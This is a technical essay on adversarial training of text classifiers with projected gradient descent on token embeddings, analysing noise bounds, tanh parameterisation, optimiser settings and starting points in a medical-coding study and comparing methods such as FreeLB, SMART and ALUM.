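The clearer gain was in interpretability. In a positive review, the noise pointed from *better* towards *worse*. In another example, replacing *this* with *that* changed a trained model's prediction from negative to positive. The first example also shows the danger of noise large enough to turn *better* into *worse*. The review might no longer be positive, but the model would still be trained to classify it as positive.

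Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, point out that the weights of Sato and colleagues can be negative, so a word may also move away from its neighbours. In Barham and Feizi's method, each word can move towards only one of its 15 nearest neighbours, and the 75% of words with the smallest noise do not move. They measured how natural the altered reviews were by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. The original reviews had a perplexity of 117.93, compared with 119.02 with Barham and Feizi's method, 122.53 with unrestricted noise and 123.86 with the method of Sato and colleagues.

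All three methods reached nearly the same accuracy (93.58%, 93.58% and 93.54%), compared with 92.69% without adversarial training. Sparse noise was more natural but did not make the classifier more accurate than the other two methods did. Barham and Feizi also observed that, after tuning, all three methods usually left a word closer to its original embedding than to any other.

In medical coding, a word's nearest neighbours could still include one that changes the diagnosis, such as "chronic" for "acute", so someone would have to filter the list.

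### How small is 10⁻⁵?

Edin and colleagues tried noise bounds of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ and chose 10⁻⁵. The original model on which they based theirs has 131 million parameters, which fits the base size of RoBERTa, with 768 numbers per embedding. The farthest that the noise can move a token is therefore

10⁻⁵ × √768 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁴

in l2 distance. With the 1,024 numbers of the large size, the answer would be 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, so little depends on this inference.

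Comparing this with other studies requires converting their bounds to noise per number and dividing by the typical size of an embedding entry. Miyato and colleagues normalise their embeddings so that the entries have a standard deviation of one. They report that ε = 5 worked very well on the film reviews. This is 0.020 per number, or 2% of a typical entry, if the noise is spread evenly over 239 words with 256 numbers each. Zhu and colleagues used a bound of 1% of the embeddings' total length when they checked whether PGD reliably finds the worst noise.

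Edin and colleagues do not report the size of their encoder's embeddings. If a typical entry were 0.05, their noise would be 0.02% of it, a hundredth of the relative size in the film-review study. For the noise to reach 1%, a typical entry would have to be only 0.001, which would give a whole embedding a length of 0.028. The researchers released their model weights, so anyone can measure the actual size.

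The noise is also tiny compared with the distances between words. With entries of about 0.05, an embedding has a length of about 1.4. Two words with a cosine similarity of 0.9, which would make them close neighbours, are then about 0.62 apart, over 2,000 times as far as the noise can move either of them. The noise could make two words identical only if their embeddings differed by no more than 0.00002 in each of the 768 entries. At this bound, PGD training can only make the classifier less sensitive to tiny changes around each word, and almost certainly cannot teach it to treat one ward's name like another's.

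Edin and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which typically changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate in one step. Their learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the noise bound. If the embeddings are trained along with the rest of the model, a single update can move a token's embedding farther than the noise can.

Such small noise could still matter in a long document because its effects add up. A summary of 6,000 tokens has about 4.6 million embedding numbers. For the noise to raise the loss by 0.01, the absolute value of the gradient would have to average only about 0.0002 per number. Finding out whether it does requires an experiment, because the value of ε alone is not enough to tell.

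Rounding can erase noise this small. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers around 0.05 are about 0.00003 apart, so adding 0.00001 to an entry of 0.05 leaves it unchanged. Anyone repeating the experiment should add the noise in 32-bit arithmetic and check that later layers don't round it away.

### Signs of a bad choice

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, use a regression with a single input to study the effect of noise. The model predicts y as θ·x, and one version of training penalises the squared difference between its predictions for x and x + δ. With a fixed δ, the best slope is

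θ = Σxy / Σ(x² + δ²)

The effect of noise depends on its size relative to the input. Suppose the true slope is 0.5 and x² averages 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a fitted slope of 0.49995, almost the same as in ordinary regression. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.495, and a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.25, half the true value.

Noise that is too large lowers a text classifier's accuracy on ordinary text. In *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues varied the PGD step size while training the language model BERT on short film reviews. Larger steps made the model more robust to word changes but less accurate on unaltered reviews, and beyond a certain size training failed to converge. In their main comparison, accuracy on unaltered reviews was 89.11% with PGD training and 92.32% without it.

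Some researchers have controlled the noise through the step size because a few small steps may never reach the bound, ε. Altinisik and colleagues cite a finding that FreeLB works better with no bound at all. When the bound is absent or never reached, the number and size of the steps limit the noise, so comparing ε values alone can be misleading.

Noise that is too small is harder to notice because nothing goes wrong. Edin and colleagues train on the ordinary loss plus half the loss on the noisy embeddings. If the noise doesn't change the loss, the total is 1.5 times the ordinary loss. AdamW largely cancels this constant factor, so the result is close to ordinary training.

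The prediction scores are consistent with the noise having been too small. On the test summaries with marked evidence, the micro F1 score, which balances missed codes against wrongly suggested ones, was 68.1% with PGD and 67.7% with ordinary training. Mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks the codes, was 72.0% for both. This is only weak evidence, because input gradient regularisation and token masking gave similar scores. Comparing the loss with and without the worst noise would test this more directly.

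The search may have favoured weak noise. If a typical embedding entry is 0.05, the largest bound they tried, 10⁻³, has the same relative size as the noise in the film-review study, and they chose a bound a hundred times smaller. They do not say which score they used to choose it. If they used the accuracy of the predicted codes, a bound that left the classifier almost unchanged would have been a safe choice, whether or not it improved the explanations.

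## Finding the worst noise: tanh parameterisation and zero start

The bound ε sets only the maximum size of the noise. The actual size depends on the search that solves the inner problem, and a weak search can leave the noise far below a bound that was already small.

Edin and colleagues call their method projected gradient descent, but their search differs from the usual one. They write the noise as a function of another array Z, which has the same N × D shape:

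δ(Z) = ε · tanh(Z)

The noise is δ = ε tanh(Z), with tanh applied to each entry of Z. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε, whatever values Z takes. Every entry of Z starts at zero, and the AdamW optimiser then adjusts Z.

The table compares this search with the clipping version implemented in Captum, a software library for explaining and testing models. Both methods repeat the steps in the middle three rows for a chosen number of rounds.

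| | Clipping | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Start | δ ← 0 | Z ← 0 |
| Compute the gradient | g ← ∂L/∂δ at X + δ | h ← ∂L/∂Z at X + ε·tanh(Z) |
| Take a step | δ ← δ + α·sign(g) | Z ← Z + AdamW's step for h |
| Enforce the bound | δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε) | (nothing to do) |
| Return | δ | ε·tanh(Z) |

Strictly speaking, the tanh version projects nothing. It is ordinary gradient ascent on a variable that has no bound.

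### Where the tanh comes from

Carlini and Wagner introduced this change of variables in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, for attacks on image classifiers. A pixel's value must stay between 0 and 1, so they wrote the altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w. Researchers still use it, for example in *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025).

In Carlini and Wagner's original attack, the tanh only keeps the image valid. They keep the change to the image small by adding its squared length to the quantity they minimise. Edin and colleagues use the tanh to limit the noise itself.

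The tanh parameterisation suits a start from zero noise. Embeddings have no valid range, so zero noise lies in the middle of the box, where the tanh is steepest. In the image version, a completely black pixel is at the edge of its range, where the tanh is flat, and Carlini and Wagner had to adjust the scale slightly to avoid dividing by zero.

Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of keeping a search inside its box: clipping after every step, clipping inside the function being optimised, and the tanh parameterisation. The table gives the average length of the change each method needed to fool a digit classifier when used with their best objective function. Smaller is better, and every attack succeeded.

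| Method | Easiest target class | Average case | Hardest target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip after every step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clip inside the function | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Tanh | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

Clipping inside the function did worst. Once a coordinate passes its limit, there is no gradient to move it back, even when that would help. The tanh smooths out this flat region, but it showed no clear advantage in the quality of the noise over plain clipping after every step.

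The tanh parameterisation works with any optimiser. Adam, on which AdamW is based, keeps running averages of past gradients. If the program clips the noise after each step, the next gradient is computed at a different point from the one the optimiser reached. Carlini and Wagner warn that clipping can therefore work poorly with momentum. They found that plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam all reached solutions of the same quality, but Adam reached them much faster.

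However, they gave each search 10,000 iterations. Adam came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. Adversarial training needs a new search for every batch of texts, so running anywhere near that many iterations would take too long. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which method is best after three or four steps.

### The gradient and its two factors of ε

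The derivative of tanh(Z) is 1 − tanh²(Z), so each entry of the noise changes with its own Z at the rate ε(1 − tanh²(Z)). By the chain rule, the gradient that the optimiser receives is

∂L/∂Z = ε · (1 − tanh²(Z)) · ∂L/∂δ

with all multiplications entry by entry. The middle factor depends only on how much of the bound the noise has used up:

| Z | Noise as a share of the bound | Slope compared with the slope at zero |
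|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 96.4% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.01 |

The noise never quite reaches the bound, because tanh(Z) equals 1 only in the limit, but this hardly matters in practice, since 99.5% of the bound is as good as all of it. The shrinking slope of tanh can matter more. If a coordinate is at 99% of the bound when changes in other coordinates flip the sign of its loss gradient, it comes back slowly, because the slope there is only 2% of its value at zero. With clipping, it would leave the bound at full speed on the next step.

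In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(Z) rounds to exactly 1 once Z is above about 9. The slope is then exactly zero, so the gradient of the loss no longer shows how to change that coordinate. An overly large learning rate could push a coordinate into this range in one step.

The factor ε has a bigger effect when the bound is tiny. It shrinks the gradient that the optimiser receives, and it shrinks the noise again when the program converts Z back into δ. Plain gradient ascent with learning rate η, starting from zero, moves an entry of the noise by about

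η · ε² · ∂L/∂δ

With ε = 10⁻⁵, the factor ε² is 10⁻¹⁰.

### One coordinate, three optimisers

Edin and colleagues do not report the learning rate of their search, so the numbers here are only illustrative. This example uses one coordinate with ε = 10⁻⁵, a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant loss gradient ∂L/∂δ of 0.01.

At Z = 0, the gradient with respect to Z is 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of plain gradient ascent sets Z to 10⁻⁸, so the noise reaches one hundred-millionth of the bound. Reaching half the bound in one step would require a learning rate of about 5.5 million.

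Adam avoids most of this problem by dividing the running average of the gradient, m, by the square root of the running average of its square, v:

Z ← Z + η · m / (√v + 10⁻⁸)

(The two averages include a correction for having started at zero.) On the first step, m is the gradient h and √v is its absolute value, so the ratio would be exactly 1 or −1 without the constant 10⁻⁸. The constant prevents division by zero, and in ordinary training it is usually negligible. Here it isn't. The first step is

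0.1 × 10⁻⁷ / (10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸) = 0.091

and the noise reaches about 9% of the bound. If the loss gradient is 10⁻⁴ instead of 0.01, the gradient with respect to Z is 10⁻⁹, only a tenth of the constant. The first step is then 0.0091, and the noise reaches about 0.9% of the bound.

In the clipping version, a sign step of ε/4 moves the noise by a quarter of the bound however small the gradient is, so the noise reaches the bound in four steps.

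| Search | Loss gradient | After 1 step | After 4 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent on Z | 0.01 | 0.000001% | 0.000004% | 0.00001% |
| Adam on Z | 0.01 | 9% | 35% | 71% |
| Adam on Z | 0.0001 | 0.9% | 3.6% | 9% |
| Sign steps of ε/4 | either | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Unlike Adam, AdamW also pulls Z slightly towards zero at each step. The table leaves out this pull, which would be about a thousandth of Z per step with common settings. It makes little difference in a short search, but it is unnecessary because the tanh already limits the noise.

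Gradients around 10⁻⁴ matter in a long summary. If they average 0.0002, noise at the full bound can raise the loss by 0.01, but Adam's first step in this example would reach only 1.7% of the bound and raise the loss by less than 0.0002.

### What Adam's constant does to the noise

The constant also changes the pattern of the noise. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a loss gradient of 10⁻³ produces a gradient with respect to Z equal to the constant. Coordinates with much larger loss gradients all take steps of nearly the same size, as they would with sign steps, while coordinates with much smaller loss gradients move in proportion to them.

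If the noise is proportional to the gradient, it partly defeats the purpose of the l-infinity bound, which was to discourage reliance on many weak cues. The loss then rises roughly in proportion to the sum of the squared gradients, so training on that noise mainly discourages large gradients. A poor search could therefore turn PGD into a weak form of input gradient regularisation.

It also makes the noise more sensitive to ε than the list of bounds suggests. With a loss gradient of 10⁻⁴ and the same learning rate of 0.1, the noise after one Adam step is:

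| Noise bound ε | Share of the bound reached | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 9% | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.9% | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The chosen bound of 10⁻⁵ is a hundred times smaller than the largest of these bounds, but the noise it produces is about a thousand times smaller.

Adam normally cancels differences in gradient scale, but it can't when the gradients are smaller than its constant. The noise then depends on whether the software sums or averages the loss. Averaging the cross-entropy over 1,000 codes instead of summing it makes every gradient 1,000 times smaller. Averaging over the texts in a batch shrinks the gradients further, so the noise for one discharge summary depends on how many others are in the batch. Steps that use only the sign of the gradient are unaffected by this scaling.

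The gradients also shrink as the classifier learns. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a code's logit is the predicted probability minus the correct label. If training raises the probability of a correct code from 0.8 to 0.998, the absolute value of this gradient falls from 0.2 to 0.002. With Adam and the tanh, the noise could therefore fade during training even though ε stays fixed.

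Carlini and Wagner had a related problem when they used cross-entropy to push images towards a chosen wrong class. The average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, near the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example, so a search from the clean input starts where the gradient is weakest.

Multiplying the loss by 1/ε during the search fixes this by cancelling the first factor of ε, which makes Adam's constant negligible for gradients like those in the example. Lowering the constant to about 10⁻¹⁵ has much the same effect. The learning rate then determines how quickly the noise grows. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step reaches 10% of the bound whether the loss gradient is 0.01 or 10⁻⁴. With a learning rate of 1, it reaches 76%, and a second step with the same loss gradient reaches about 96%.

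Another option is to divide the gradient by its overall length before each step, so that the step is equally long whether or not the model is confident. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do this in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, which uses PGD on token embeddings to find altered texts that fool a classifier. Unlike a sign step, this division keeps the relative sizes of the gradients, which suits their bound on the length of the noise for the whole text.

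For an l-infinity bound as small as 10⁻⁵, clipped sign steps seem the safer choice. They need no special constant or rescaled loss, and in Carlini and Wagner's long searches, plain clipping produced adversarial examples about as good as those produced with tanh. Adam has a further drawback in short searches because its momentum delays changes of direction. After ten equal gradients in one direction, its running average of gradients changes sign only after five equally large gradients in the opposite direction.

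### How long was the search?

Edin and colleagues do not state the number of search steps either, but their running times allow a rough guess. Ordinary training took about 8 hours and PGD training about 36, or 4.5 times as long. Each PGD training step needs one pass through the model for the clean text, one for the noisy text and one for each round of the search. If all passes take equally long, that leaves time for two or three rounds. A search round can skip the gradients of the model's parameters, which makes it faster, so there may have been about four.

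This guess assumes that both runs lasted the same number of epochs (passes through the training data). Input gradient regularisation also took about 36 hours, although it has no search, so running time is only a rough guide to the number of rounds.

Even if there were four rounds, the size of the noise would depend heavily on the search settings. With a learning rate of 1 and a rescaled loss, the noise would have come close to the bound. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would have reached at most about 38% of the bound. If the search used the model's learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, it would have reached at most 0.02% of the bound. The released code should show which of these cases is closest.

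Numerical precision might also have weakened the search. A configuration file on Hugging Face appears to come from a run of the same code with input gradient regularisation. It turns on mixed precision, so part of the calculation uses 16-bit arithmetic. The smallest positive number in the usual 16-bit format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and gradients much smaller than that become zero. Programs usually prevent this by multiplying the loss by a large number before backpropagation and dividing the gradients by it afterwards. The search for noise needs the same scaling, which is easy to forget because the search has its own optimiser.

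### Starting from zero or at random

Starting from zero makes the search repeatable. With dropout turned off, the same model and text give the same noise every time, apart from small numerical differences. The search also begins with the gradient at the clean text, so its first step goes in the direction that raises the loss fastest under a local approximation. A program could reuse this gradient from the pass that trains the model on the clean text. The model ignores padding tokens, so their gradient is zero and their noise stays at zero.

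A random start can make the loss lower than it was without noise, as it did in the three-number example, and the first step then has to make up the difference. But random starts explore more of the box, and if the search can get stuck, using several of them gives it more chances to find worse noise. For images, Mądry and colleagues found nearly the same loss from many random starts, so the starting point may not matter much when the search is long enough.

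The starting point matters a lot in one-step training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on noise from a single sign step. Classifiers trained with a zero start did not withstand full PGD attacks, but those trained with a random start were about as robust as classifiers trained with PGD. Starting from the previous batch's noise worked almost as well, and they concluded that the key was a nonzero start.

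*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) describes the failure of the zero start as catastrophic overfitting, in which the model trains for some time and then abruptly loses its resistance to PGD. The model can still withstand the one-step noise it trains on, so a researcher who logs only the training loss may not notice.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that the random start helps mainly by making the noise smaller. Wong and colleagues drew the start uniformly between −ε and ε and took a step of 1.25ε. If the gradient is positive, an entry that starts at −0.5ε ends at 0.75ε, and only entries that start above −0.25ε reach the bound. The root-mean-square size of an entry is then 0.89ε, compared with ε for a full step from zero. The gradient at the starting point predicts the loss more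 accurately over a shorter distance.

Random starts also have limited benefit at larger bounds. With a bound of 16/255, one-step training with a random start gave 22.24% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 30.65% for training with ten-step PGD. This failure makes sense if random starts work by shortening the noise, because the linear approximation gets worse over longer distances. There is no obvious reason to expect it if they work by exploring the box.

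The experiments in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, one-step training from zero did not lead to catastrophic overfitting with a small step of 4/255, but larger steps made it more likely. Step size seems to matter at least as much as the starting point.

The zero start in the medical-coding study is therefore probably not a problem in itself. The search probably took more than one step, and the noise was tiny and may have stayed well inside the bound. The results on catastrophic overfitting also come from images, where the noise was much larger relative to the input.

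A random start could hide a weak search. Uniform random noise has an average absolute size of half the bound. If each Adam step moves a coordinate by only 1% of the bound, the noise is still almost entirely random after four steps, and training would do little more than add random noise to the embeddings. Yuan and colleagues also start from uniform random noise, but they divide it by the size of the text, and their normalised steps do not shrink with the gradient.

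For a random start with the tanh, it is better to draw the noise first and then compute Z from it. For a uniform draw u between −1 and 1, Z is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of u. Drawing Z itself from a wide distribution puts too many coordinates on the flat parts of the curve. With a normal distribution of standard deviation 3, 62% of the coordinates would start beyond 90% of the bound.

### A loss that is flat at zero

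The zero start works for Edin and colleagues because the loss in their search compares the noisy predictions with the correct labels. This loss almost always has a gradient at the clean text, because the predicted probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1.

Other methods search for noise that changes the model's predictions as much as possible, regardless of the correct labels. The loss then measures the difference between the noisy and the clean predictions. At zero noise this difference is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero.

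In the three-number example, such a loss could be the squared change in the score, (w·δ)². Its gradient is 2(w·δ)w, which is (0, 0, 0) at δ = 0, even though the noise (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10) changes the score by 0.35. Plain ascent therefore stays at zero, whatever the learning rate or number of steps. So do Adam, because both of its running averages are zero, and sign steps, because the sign of zero is zero.

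A tiny random start is enough to avoid the zero gradient at δ = 0. With δ = (0.001, 0, 0), the gradient of the squared change is (0.008, −0.004, 0.002), and a sign step goes to a corner that changes the score as much as possible. The random start only has to be large enough that the gradient doesn't round to zero. If the search uses Adam, the gradient also has to be large compared with the constant in Adam's denominator.

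### What to log

A PGD search can fail without producing an error message. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for an attack library, shows a PGD attack after which the classifier still gets essentially everything right. The tutorial logs the loss and gradient size during the search and covers two possible causes, a step that is too small and a gradient that is zero. If the gradient is clearly above zero but the loss stays flat, a larger step is the obvious thing to try. If the gradient is zero, the search needs a different start, a different loss or better numerical precision.

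For PGD training on text, a researcher should record at least the following, separately for each stage of training:

- The loss gain, which is the loss on X + δ minus the loss on X. Both measurements need dropout turned off, since otherwise random differences between the two passes could be larger than the effect of the noise. A useful yardstick is ε times the sum of the absolute loss gradients at the clean text, which approximates the largest possible gain when the noise is small. If this is 0.01 and the measured gain is 0.0002, the search has found only about 2% of what was available. A negative gain may mean that someone forgot to reverse the sign of the loss, because standard optimisers minimise.
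- The share of coordinates near the bound, for example those beyond 90% of it. With the tanh, these are the entries where Z is above 1.47 or below −1.47. The count should leave out padding. A low share together with a low loss gain suggests that the steps are too small or too few. A high share together with a low gain suggests that the bound itself is too small, or that the search has gone in the wrong direction.
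- The gain from random noise of equal size. The fairest comparison takes the noise that the search found and flips the sign of each entry at random, which keeps every entry's size. If the original noise raises the loss no more than the flipped version does, the search has added nothing to random noise.

Another useful check is to run ten clipped sign steps of ε/4 from zero on a few hundred texts, using the same model, and compare the loss gain with that from AdamW with the tanh. If the sign steps raise the loss much more, the problem is in the search, and changing ε would be the wrong fix.

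## Training the classifier on the noise

Once the search has finished, the training step holds the noise fixed and updates the classifier's parameters. This is the outer problem. Edin and colleagues approach it by minimising

L(f(X), y) + λ₂ · L(f(X + δ*), y)

where δ* is the noise from the search and L is the binary cross-entropy. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean summary, and the second is the loss on the same summary with the noise added. They set λ₂ = 0.5, so the noisy copy counts half as much as the clean one.

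### Clean text, noisy text or the difference between them

The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues has no term for the loss on clean inputs, so the model trains only on noisy ones. FreeLB, a PGD variant for language models, also trains only on noisy inputs.

Another option is to compare the model's clean and noisy predictions with each other. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, fine-tuned language models with the loss

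L(f(X), y) + λ · max over δ of D(f(X + δ), f(X))

D is the symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a single code with clean probability p and noisy probability q, it equals (p − q) times the difference between their log-odds. Jiang and colleagues credit the penalty to earlier work by Miyato and others, who called it virtual adversarial training. Searching for the noise that changes the prediction most doesn't require the correct label, so the penalty also works on unlabelled text.

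The table gives the three losses for one code that belongs to the text, with λ = 1 in the last column.

| Clean probability | Noisy probability | Noisy loss only | Clean loss + half the noisy loss | Clean loss + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.45 | 2.30 |

In the last row, the model is wrong but stable, so D is zero and only the clean loss pushes the model towards the right answer. Without a clean loss, a model that gave every text the same probabilities would have the lowest possible loss.

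The difference penalty has an advantage when labels are wrong. Suppose a summary describes pneumonia but the human coder forgot to assign its code. Edin and colleagues' loss function trains the model towards the wrong label twice, once on the clean text and once on the noisy text. With the difference penalty, only the term for the clean text uses the wrong label.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, used this penalty in an algorithm called ALUM and found it better than the label-based loss, especially where labels might be unreliable. Their example is pre-training, where a model fills in hidden words and only the original word counts as correct, even when others would fit equally well. They gave the penalty a weight of 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning. Manual medical coding is error-prone, so the difference penalty would be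 a natural alternative to try there.

### How the clean term weakens the noise

In the three-number example from the first section, one step of training on the noisy input alone left the third weight unchanged, because the noise could cancel the third input. With the combined loss, the same step adds (0.169, −0.059, 0.022) to the weights. The third weight rises by as much as in ordinary training, because using that input still lowers the clean term.

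A short calculation shows how much this matters in general. For small noise, the worst-case loss is roughly L + ε·G, where G is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. The combined loss is then

L + λ₂(L + ε·G) = (1 + λ₂)·L + λ₂·ε·G

AdamW largely ignores a constant factor, so dividing by 1 + λ₂ changes little and gives

L + [λ₂ / (1 + λ₂)] · ε · G

With λ₂ = 0.5, the fraction is one third, so training on the combined loss with ε = 10⁻⁵ is roughly like training on noisy text alone with ε = 3.3 × 10⁻⁶.

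This also means that λ₂ and ε have partly overlapping effects. Edin and colleagues searched over both, and some of the combinations in their search are nearly equivalent in this approximation. For example, λ₂ = 0.1 with ε = 10⁻⁴ and λ₂ = 0.01 with ε = 10⁻³ both give an effective bound of about 10⁻⁵.

Even with a small bound, the PGD penalty need not be weak. Their input gradient regularisation adds 10⁻⁵ times the Euclidean length of the gradient, while PGD with a perfect search would add 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ times G. If the gradient of a 6,000-token summary were spread evenly over its 4.6 million embedding numbers, G would be about 2,100 times the Euclidean length, and the PGD penalty would be about 700 times as strong. If PGD had less effect than input gradient regularisation, a weak search would be a more likely reason than the small bound.

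### One full update

With the loss and zero start of Edin and colleagues, a training step with K search rounds runs as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings X for a batch of texts and set Z to zero.
2. Run the model on X + ε·tanh(Z), compute the loss, backpropagate to Z and let the search's optimiser adjust Z. Do this K times, with the model's parameters fixed.
3. Compute δ* from the final Z and treat it as a constant, so that the next gradients do not flow back through the search.
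4. Run the model on X and on X + δ*, and add the two losses with weights 1 and 0.5.
5. Backpropagate to the model's parameters, including the embedding table if it is trainable, and update them.
6. Discard Z, δ* and the running averages of the search's optimiser.

Step 2 can easily corrupt the parameter update in step 5. Libraries such as PyTorch add up the gradients from successive backward passes until the program clears them. If the search also computes gradients for the model's parameters and the program doesn't clear them, they are added to that update. The search usually works with the negative of the loss because standard optimisers minimise. The leftover gradients therefore have the wrong sign and train the model to do worse on noisy text. Requesting only the gradient with respect to Z avoids this and saves some computation.

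The program discards the noise because it is specific to one batch of texts and one state of the model. An image method can carry noise over to the next batch because every image has the same grid of pixels. In text, row 5 of the noise might belong to the token *onia* in one summary and to a comma in the next.

Dropout complicates the search because it switches off a different random part of the model in each pass. The first search round finds noise that raises the loss of one network, the second adjusts it for another, and the final training pass uses a third. Zhu and colleagues avoid this in FreeLB by keeping the same dropout mask for all passes within an update. They compared fixed and changing masks on three language tasks, using RoBERTa-large and three search rounds, and reported median scores over five runs.

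| Task | Ordinary training | New mask in each round | Same mask throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 85.61 | 87.14 | 88.13 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 67.57 | 69.31 | 71.12 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 90.69 | 90.93 | 91.42 |

Keeping the mask helped on all three tasks, but the improvements were about as large as the standard deviation between runs (0.7 to 1.3 points).

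If the clean and noisy passes use different dropout masks, their predictions differ even when the noise is zero. A difference penalty then partly trains the model to resist dropout, and with a very small ε this could be its main effect.

Edin and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.2 but did not describe how they handled the dropout masks. Anyone repeating their experiment should keep the same mask throughout each update or turn dropout off during the search.

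### What the search costs

With the combined loss, an update with K search rounds takes K + 2 forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. In the medical-coding study, a run on an A100 graphics processor took about 36 hours instead of 8.

The researchers trained each model with ten random seeds, which comes to about 360 GPU hours for PGD and 80 for ordinary training. Tuning takes additional GPU hours. They considered eight values of λ₂, four of ε and two learning rates, which make 64 combinations, and a full run of each would take about 2,300 GPU hours. They used random search, which tries only some of the combinations.

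Input gradient regularisation took as long as PGD because its loss contains a gradient, so training has to backpropagate through a backward pass. Token masking was much faster, requiring 2.5 hours of fine-tuning on top of an ordinarily trained model.

SMART and ALUM limit the extra computation by using a single search round. According to Liu and colleagues, this adds two forward passes and one backward pass to each training step. They trained one BERT model for a million steps, using ALUM in the second half, and trained an ordinary model for 1.6 million steps to match the computing time. An ALUM step therefore took about 2.2 times as long as an ordinary one.

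### Reusing the search gradients

FreeLB saves computation by using gradients that PGD normally throws away. In a search round, the backward pass that computes the gradient with respect to the noise can also compute the gradient with respect to the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB therefore works like this:

1. Draw random starting noise δ₀.
2. Run the model on the noisy text and backpropagate once to get both gradients.
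3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move the noise in the direction that raises the loss, and keep it within the bound.
5. After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the parameters once, using the running total.

An update takes K passes, compared with K + 1 for training on noisy text alone and K + 2 for the combined loss. An earlier method, FreeAT, updates the parameters after every round. Zhu and colleagues point out that its noise is always slightly out of date because it was computed for the previous parameters.

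Reusing the gradients changes the objective. PGD minimises the loss at the worst noise it finds, while FreeLB minimises the average loss over the points it passes on the way there:

(1/K) · [ L(X + δ₀) + L(X + δ₁) + … + L(X + δₖ₋₁) ]

In the three-number example, the loss was 0.233 at the random start, 0.292 after one step and 0.341 after two. With three passes, PGD can take two search steps and train on the last point, where the loss is 0.341. FreeLB with K = 3 trains on all three points, with an average loss of 0.289, then moves the noise once more without training on the result. With K = 2, it would train on the first two points and move the noise to the third, but would not train on that one.

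FreeLB therefore puts less weight on the worst case but trains on more varied noise. Zhu and colleagues compare this to training on a batch K times as large, and argue that learning to withstand noise of several sizes should help the model on new text. If the search started from zero noise, the first point would be the clean text, so the objective would include the clean loss. With K = 3, the clean text would get a third of the weight, compared with two thirds in the loss of Edin and colleagues.

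### Accuracy on ordinary text

Many researchers adopted these methods to raise accuracy on unaltered text. The gains were surprising at first, because adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the average score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, improved less, from 88.5 to 88.8.

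Jiang and colleagues designed SMART to reduce overfitting when labelled data are scarce, and their results mostly fit that purpose. With BERT-base, accuracy on RTE, a small dataset, rose from 63.5% to 71.2%. On MNLI, a related task with 393,000 training examples, it rose only from 84.5% to 85.6%. SMART also penalises large changes in the model's predictions from one update to the next, so the noise may not explain the whole improvement.

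Part of the benefit can also come from the extra computation. On the question-answering test SQuAD v1.1, the BERT model that Liu and colleagues pre-trained with ALUM scored 90.8, compared with 88.5 for a model given ordinary pre-training for the same number of steps. An ordinary model trained for about as much time as the ALUM model scored 89.6, so the extra training time accounts for nearly half of the difference.

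SMART and ALUM limited the noise to 10⁻⁵ per coordinate, as did the medical-coding study by Edin and colleagues. The SMART and ALUM results are the best reason to think such small noise can affect training, but their searches were very different from the one in that study. SMART's search divides the gradient by its largest entry and takes one step of size 10⁻³, a hundred times the bound. After clipping, almost every coordinate whose gradient is more than a few per cent of the largest is at the bound. The search in the medical-coding study may have stopped far short of the bound. Dropout could also account for some of the improvement in SMART and ALUM if the clean and noisy passes used different masks.

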